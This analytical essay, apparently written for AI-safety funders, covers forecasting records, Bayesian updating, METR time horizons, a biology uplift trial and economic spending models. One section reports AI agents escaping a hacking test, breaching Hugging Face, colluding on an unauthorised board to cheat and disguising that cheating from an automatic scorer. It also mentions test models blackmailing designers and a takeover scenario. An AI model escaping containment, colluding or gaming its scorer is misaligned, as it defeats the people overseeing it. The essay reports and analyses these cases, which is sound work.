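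A later LEAP survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters had been more conservative about AI than the experts, so at least on this question they seem to have learned from their errors, or perhaps overcorrected.

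Some of LEAP's figures can't be scored as probabilities. The institute first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* that the question had asked for something else, and the institute changed its wording. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel's members would pick the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. Someone certain that rapid progress won't happen could give the same answer if they expect 23% of their colleagues to disagree.

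### Predictions that ran ahead of events

By contrast, people who make bold public statements about AI often overestimate how fast it will progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and four were wrong. AI did not make radiologists obsolete, and by the end of 2025 it was not writing 90% of code, was not smarter than any human and, in the site's judgement, had not joined the workforce as agents. The correct prediction was that AI would win the Olympiad gold medal, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. However, the site picks the loudest claims it can find, which are probably bolder than the average forecast.

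The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, also described faster progress than occurred. It gives dates for the steps by which AI systems might automate AI research and then escape human control. The missed early dates are weak evidence that the later steps won't happen. If AI progressed at two thirds of the scenario's pace, for example, an event two years away in the scenario would take three years, and a funder would have an extra year to prepare.

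Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, but some prominent people in the industry expected AI to change jobs and daily life sooner than it did. The second error is at least as relevant to a funder, because a catastrophe is a change in the world. It would therefore be a mistake to correct every AI forecast upwards because the forecasts of test scores were too low.

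It is also unclear whether the benchmark errors will continue. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI as an anomaly, a field where the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and the blog counts this among their failures. (The Millennium problems are famous questions in mathematics, with a million dollars offered for each.)

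Some researchers told the blog that the misses need no special explanation. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and because AI abilities tend to rise together, one surprise lasting from 2022 to 2026 could have produced the whole list. Others suspect the forecasters' method of slightly adjusting a base rate, which in AI may do worse than trusting a big idea such as scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. A funder who accepts the first explanation should take new forecasts at face value, while one who blames the method should expect AI to arrive earlier than forecast again.

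AI forecasters are now good enough that a funder might use them instead of human forecasters. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the bots, like human forecasters, have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a bot to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because it raises all its forecasts about AI without working out the consequences of that progress.

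### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Nearly all these records cover short periods. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that Philip Tetlock helped to run, mostly asked about events one to six months away. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But a funder who needs a probability for 2100 is asking about a period some ninety times as long as those 300 days.

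In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed older forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and learned little from them. Many were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the sources researchers found covered other years. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so getting half of their predictions right might have been excellent or terrible.

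There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasters with, which matters because anyone can build a perfect record by predicting only the obvious. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, since even the organisers of the best-known exercises apparently never went back to check whether the forecasts were right. The studies could seldom show why one method did better than another, because hardly any were designed as experiments. Muehlhauser also doubted that the questions resembled the ones a grantmaker asks.

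Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had better data in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They examined forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, with probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants judged how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and the 1997 group also judged whether 40 national borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability. It has an unfair advantage because Tetlock and colleagues set that probability to the actual frequency, which they knew only in hindsight.

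| Question and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a declaration above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they weren't simply raising more alarms. On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage at any forecast range, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

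Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while political scientists have nothing comparable for secession. Forecasting an AI catastrophe is probably more like forecasting border changes, because nobody has an established science of how very capable AI systems would behave or how governments and companies would respond to them.

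The study shows that long-range skill is possible, but it gives little idea of how common it is. The specialists' success depended on three events: the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that they posed easy questions in a quiet period of history. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. They could not express the difference between 0.1% and 1% on that scale, which is the difference a funder of AI safety most needs to know.

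### From a good record to a probability of catastrophe

In 1997, participants in the same study estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question close to the funder's own. The nuclear specialists, who went on to have the better forecasting record, gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so relying only on the group with the better record would have barely changed a funder's estimate for that period.

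Even the specialists' better score on nuclear war depended partly on luck. If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than the generalists, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5%, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding a war for the full 25 years.

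Safe years are weak evidence about which forecast of a rare catastrophe is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe in a given century at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and a funder thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first forecaster gives a safe century a 99% chance and the second gives it 90%, so if the century passes safely, the funder's confidence in the first should rise from 50% to 52.4%. The funder's own estimate for the following century falls from 5.5% to 5.3%. A single safe year would raise that confidence only to 50.02%, ten safe centuries would raise it to 72%, and reaching 95% would take 31 centuries.

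The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 have the same problem. Superforecasters put the probability at 0.01% and AI experts put it at 0.35%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a funder who began with equal confidence in the two groups should be 50.09% confident in the superforecasters. If one does occur, the funder should be 97% confident in the experts, but the money would have been more useful before the catastrophe.

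Funders would learn more about forecasters' accuracy by asking many questions about unlikely events than by waiting a long time for the answer to one. Suppose two forecasters answer a series of independent questions, one always saying 1% and the other always saying 10%, and 1% is correct. After about 40 questions, a funder would typically be 95% confident in the forecaster who is right. Telling 0.1% from 1% would take about 440 questions. Funders could commission such questions now, for example about rare industrial accidents or power failures. Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of extreme risks with the logarithm of the probability instead of the Brier score, because the logarithm penalizes forecasters much more for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

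Skill at estimating rare accidents might not carry over to AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Questions about AI are also rarely independent. The experts' probabilities for the tournament's four AI outcomes multiply to about 0.2%, and the superforecasters' to about 0.003%. If the outcomes are treated as four separate tests, the experts did 65 times as well, and a funder who started with equal weights on the two groups would now give the experts 98%. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If the funder counts them as one event,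 using each group's average probability, the experts did only 2.5 times as well and get a weight of 72%.

These weights change the estimate of p. With equal weights, the two groups' medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, 12% and 2.13%, average 7.1%. Counting the AI outcomes as one event raises the average to 9.2%, and counting them as four raises it to 11.8%. Using all 38 questions, on which the groups did equally well, would leave the average at 7.1%. Any case for favouring one group based on the tournament's results therefore depends on which questions are counted.

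All of these weights rest on the assumption that people who are right about test scores will also be right about disasters. The eight-week debate between worried and sceptical forecasters gives a reason to doubt this. The two sides expected similar progress in AI, so their records of predicting that progress would not have distinguished them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the lack of good short-range proxies for long-run outcomes as a basic obstacle for tournaments on this subject.

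Carlsmith's six steps give an idea of how much a capability forecast can matter. The forecast bears mainly on the first step, whether anyone can affordably build such systems by 2070. Raising the probability of that step from 65% to 100% raises his final estimate from 5% to 8%. The estimate might rise further if the systems came so early that nobody had time to make them safe, but that is again a judgement about safety and politics.

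The forecasters' mistakes about AI progress matter for estimates of risk in the next few years. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written extensively about advanced AI, would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. Their low estimates of catastrophe by 2030 presumably relied on expecting that no such system would exist by then. A funder who now thinks such a system is much more likely by 2030 should raise those estimates. The size of the increase depends on how likely the system would be to do catastrophic harm once built, and none of the resolved questions tested anyone's judgement about that.

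## What tests and incidents involving AI systems add to the case

Some funders now say events have begun to confirm what they once believed on theoretical grounds. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it increasingly saw the theoretical arguments for catastrophic risk "supported by empirical evidence". It cited OpenAI's GPT-5, which had reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. It also cited artificial tests in which models secretly rewrote their code or tried to blackmail their designers, and a survey about epidemics. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) calls the risks "no longer hypothetical" because Anthropic's Claude Mythos can break into computer networks without human help.

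Founders Pledge made five grants on this basis, totaling about $1.16 million. None of them deals mainly with hacking, and $700,000 of the money pays for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. Founders Pledge treated evidence of one danger as a reason to work on others, which makes sense only if the dangers have a common cause.

### From an observation to a new probability

A funder can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an observation should change the probability that a danger is real. The funder converts the probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation if the danger is real divided by its chance if the danger is not real.

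Suppose a funder thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that AI will cause a catastrophe unless someone does more to prevent it. AI agents then break into a company's computers. The funder thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 19, and the probability rises to 13.6%. If the second chance were 50% instead of 20%, the ratio would be only 1.2 and the probability would rise to 5.9%.

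A difference of that size can determine whether a donor should make a grant. With the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, the imaginary grant to the mathematicians' institute cost about $9,000 per expected death avoided, above the donor's bar of $5,000. A ratio of 3 lowers the cost to about $3,200, so the donor should make the grant, but a ratio of 1.2 lowers it only to about $7,700, which is still above the bar.

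If no break-in happens, the same funder should lower its estimate from 5% to 2.6%, because with chances of 60% and 20%, the absence of a break-in is half as likely in the dangerous world (40%) as in the safe one (80%). Incidents may also share a cause, as the forecasters' AI questions did. Three independent incidents, each with a ratio of 3, would raise 5% to 59%. If all three happened because one company set up its tests badly, the estimate should stay much closer to 13.6%, the estimate after one incident.

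### Task horizons

METR, the testing organisation, produces one of the most widely shared measurements of AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

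*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks the model completes half the time. It reports that horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart, but warned that the test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

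A horizon describes how hard a task is, but people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unsupervised. An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't do half of all two-hour jobs. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

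The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A funder shouldn't treat each doubling as an equal step towards a dangerous system.

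Agents also do worse on real research than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from figures like these that the well-known charts exaggerate both what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. He is probably right about what AI can do now, but the agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

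METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe AI abilities that are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

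Outsiders can check less and less of this evidence. METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so a funder has to take METR's interpretation largely on trust.

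Even perfect measurements of ability would barely change the odds that AI is dangerous. The worried and sceptical forecasters who debated for eight weeks expected similar progress in AI, so observing that progress would give a likelihood ratio close to 1. The horizons are more useful for helping a funder judge how soon a project has to produce results.

### AI help in a biology laboratory

Testing an AI system on its own also leaves out the person who would misuse it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners learn the laboratory skills involved in making a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and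 a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

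This result is weak evidence that AI gives beginners no help. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It would therefore find no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. A funder who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. Participants also received the equipment and materials and worked on separate tasks, so completing those tasks did not show that anyone could carry out a whole project alone.

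The trial's models are now more than a year old, and their errors explain part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that most lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%. The models had often given wrong advice at a step that needed no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, but only a new trial could show whether better advice is enough.

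### A forecast with a condition attached

To use a test score or a trial in a funding decision, a funder has to know how much it changes the probability of harm. Experts can estimate this with a conditional forecast, in which they say in advance what the risk would be if a test came out a certain way. The survey that Coefficient Giving cited, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected such forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments.

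Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it within months of the survey. This was another forecast of test scores that proved too low.

A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. A government willing to pay $10 million per expected death avoided would spend up to $12 billion a year to remove the whole increase, while a donor willing to pay $5,000 would spend up to $6 million. The survey also helps to estimate r, the share of the risk that the work removes. In a scenario where AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting round their safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.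 Together the two measures would remove about two thirds of the risk, but a funder would still have to estimate how likely a grant is to bring about either one.

The test result confirmed only that AI had met the condition. Whether the risk then rose fivefold is still a matter of opinion, and later forecasters don't seem to have thought it did. Several months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the biology trial for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate of the chance of a similar epidemic in 2028 was still 0.3%. This was a different panel, and the middle half of its answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the two medians may match by chance. Some members may also not have heard about o3's score. But if most of them had believed the earlier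 forecast and known that AI had met its condition, the median should have been about 1.5%.

Before they saw the trial's results, these forecasters expected 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and the median rose to 0.7%. A hypothetical fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled this panel's initial estimate, whereas the other panel's estimate had risen fivefold in response to a score on a troubleshooting test. It is hard to see why a test score should raise the estimate more than success in the laboratory.

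An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is also far smaller than the catastrophes many of these funders hope to prevent. One that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 8,000 times as many people, and the survey gives no estimate of how often an epidemic of the smaller size would grow that large.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, with some of their usual restrictions removed, when they got out of the test environment. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

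*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents worked hard to disguise their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

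The investigators saw about 1,300 records of agents' work, nearly all from a single week, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the planned repairs from the investigation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, so some of the funder's most striking evidence comes from an organisation it supports.

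Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, thinks the incident should change people's minds a great deal. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that this presence could grow until they controlled the company.

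Cotra's surprise does not measure the likelihood ratio. If the incident had a 2% chance in the dangerous world and a 1% chance in the safe one, it would surprise everybody but have a ratio of only 2. The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence, because people worried about a takeover had more reason than sceptics to expect large-scale cooperation against the operators' wishes.

In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. She says talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility. If she is right, any capable system under such loose supervision might have done the same, even in a world where careful companies can keep AI under control, which would put the ratio near 1. But according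 to Axios, researchers say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Khlaaf's explanation is less reassuring than it first appears, because a company that neglects basic precautions with today's agents may also neglect them with more dangerous ones, and a catastrophe caused by carelessness would be just as harmful. Her view affects what a funder should support more than whether to fund anything. If the faults are fixable, r is higher for security audits and enforceable standards than for new mathematics. In an example from Founders Pledge, one of its grantees showed that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, and Google then cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

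Companies may also fix such faults without a donor's help, which lowers the counterfactual share, c. The time OpenAI staff spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the company responded to the breach.

Further investigation could narrow the disagreement about the ratio. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators would need enough access to run the same models in similar situations and see whether the behaviour returns, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases. Khlaaf's reading would gain support if the agents behaved well under ordinary supervision, and Cotra's would if they kept cooperating to cheat in many different settings.

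A funder who has to decide before then can average over the two readings. Suppose the incident had a 60% chance of happening in the dangerous world, and the funder can't tell whether its chance in the safe world was 20% or 50%. Weighting those two figures equally gives 35% for the safe world. The incident is then 1.7 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, which raises the funder's probability of being in the dangerous world from 5% to 8.3%.

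## Economic models of how much a society should spend

To turn a probability of catastrophe into a budget, someone has to put a price on what would be lost. American agencies already use such a price, the value of a statistical life, when they decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, economists estimate it from what people pay for smoke alarms, how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs, and what they tell surveys they would pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

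Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this price to human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He first calculates that, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per head in a year. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. The calculation counts only people now alive, and only their interest in their own survival.

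The $100,000 per person is the value of removing the whole risk. Removing a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person, so the right budget depends on how much of the risk the spending removes.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports his figure by pointing to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans stayed at home and closed businesses in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. This cost nearly 4% of GDP. He suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

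Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison also counts only people who died despite the precautions (the 0.3%). It should count the deaths that the precautions prevented, because the lost income paid for preventing them.

Chevalier (2025), commenting on Jones's work in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. By contrast, a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Lashkari, in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is unclear what a society would buy with its spending on AI risk. He offers climate change as another benchmark and puts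 current American spending on it at 0.6–1.2%. These precedents show that voters sometimes tolerate costs of this size, but not how much a society ought to spend.

### Jones's model

In the full model, a typical person has an income y and spends x of it on reducing the risk. The extinction risk, δ(x), falls as spending rises, and the person either dies at the end of the period or goes on to enjoy the rest of life. The person chooses x to maximise

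u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × L

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming what is left after the spending, L is the value of the remaining life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending should rise until giving up another dollar of consumption reduces satisfaction by as much as the added chance of survival is worth, which is where u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × β × L.

Jones assumes that some of the risk will remain whatever anyone does, and that spending removes the rest with diminishing returns:

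δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − m + m × e^(−kx))

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, m is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and k measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets k by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if a society spent a year's GDP on the problem, and his baseline answer is half.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
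| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the spending to 8.3%. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%.

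He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range, and repeated the exercise with some concern for future generations and with a higher maximum risk.

| Simulation | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs where it is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges above | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some value on future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
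| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

A society should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this test by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the years until the danger arrives (10), and the value of removing all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP (0.6). Spending is worthwhile if the product exceeds 1, and here it is 3. The product would fall below 1 if spending were a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

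### A mismatch of units

That test should not include the number of years. Jones counts spending in ten-year blocks, so 15.8% means 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years, but he values a life in single years of consumption. This makes the benefit look ten times as large as it should relative to the cost.

Converting the figures to dollars shows the error. Paying 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. The payments lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, a quarter of the cost. In slides from August 2025, Jones states the baseline assumption more plainly: spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At his own value of $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000.

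Once the units match, optimal spending in Jones's baseline is zero. Of the twelve cases in the table of results, only the one that values future generations still justifies any spending, about 5% of GDP a year. Most of the simulations would probably give zero too.

The model still supports very large budgets for anyone who thinks the risk is much higher. With matched units, the best spending for a 5% risk of extinction within ten years is 8.3% of GDP a year, the figure Jones reports for a 0.5% risk. Whether 5% is reasonable depends on which expert and forecaster estimates one believes. The short calculation avoids the error because it divides a single sum of $100,000 over the years.

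### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a model of this kind. They argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. Many philosophers who worry about extinction argue instead that it would prevent the lives of an enormous number of future people. Shulman and Thornley think that argument is unsuitable for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

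They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together give each American about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within the next decade. They then consider a package of measures that includes vaccine research, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

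Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of dying in one by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. They discount the benefit by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this, $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if only they are counted. If the package lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefit is over five times the cost. With $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate as well, it is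 over 20 times the cost.

They defend the 0.1 points by claiming that, in a large set of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar but concede that a full defence would need more space. At 0.05 points, the benefit on their cautious assumptions is $323 billion and the package fails the cost-benefit test.

Health economists often use a lower value, $50,000 for each year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis. They calculate that at $100,000 a year the package is worth $412 billion, just above its cost. At $50,000 it would be worth about $206 billion, which would not justify its cost unless it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

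We can also learn little about AI spending from the case for the whole package, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they prevented only pandemics like Covid-19, so the AI measures need to be assessed separately. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by as little as 1 in 65,000. But Shulman and Thornley expected steeply diminishing returns, and they wrote when the world spent less than $100 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving alone is on track to commit over ten times that in 2026, so some of the easiest gains may be gone.

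Chevalier questions whether people value preventing extinction as the sum of the individual lives saved. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence, and that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population by about 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. The spending implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Most Americans support asteroid defence, so the low figure may reflect difficulty in judging small probabilities rather than indifference. Countries also have a reason to let others pay. This incentive doesn't weaken Shulman and Thornley's calculations, which count only American lives, but it makes governments less likely to act on them.

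### How well the money works

The two analyses disagree about how much spending reduces risk. If GDP means American GDP, about $31 trillion, then with Jones's baseline inputs the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction 22 times as large. Their figure also covers pandemics and nuclear war, and neither figure comes from a measurement.

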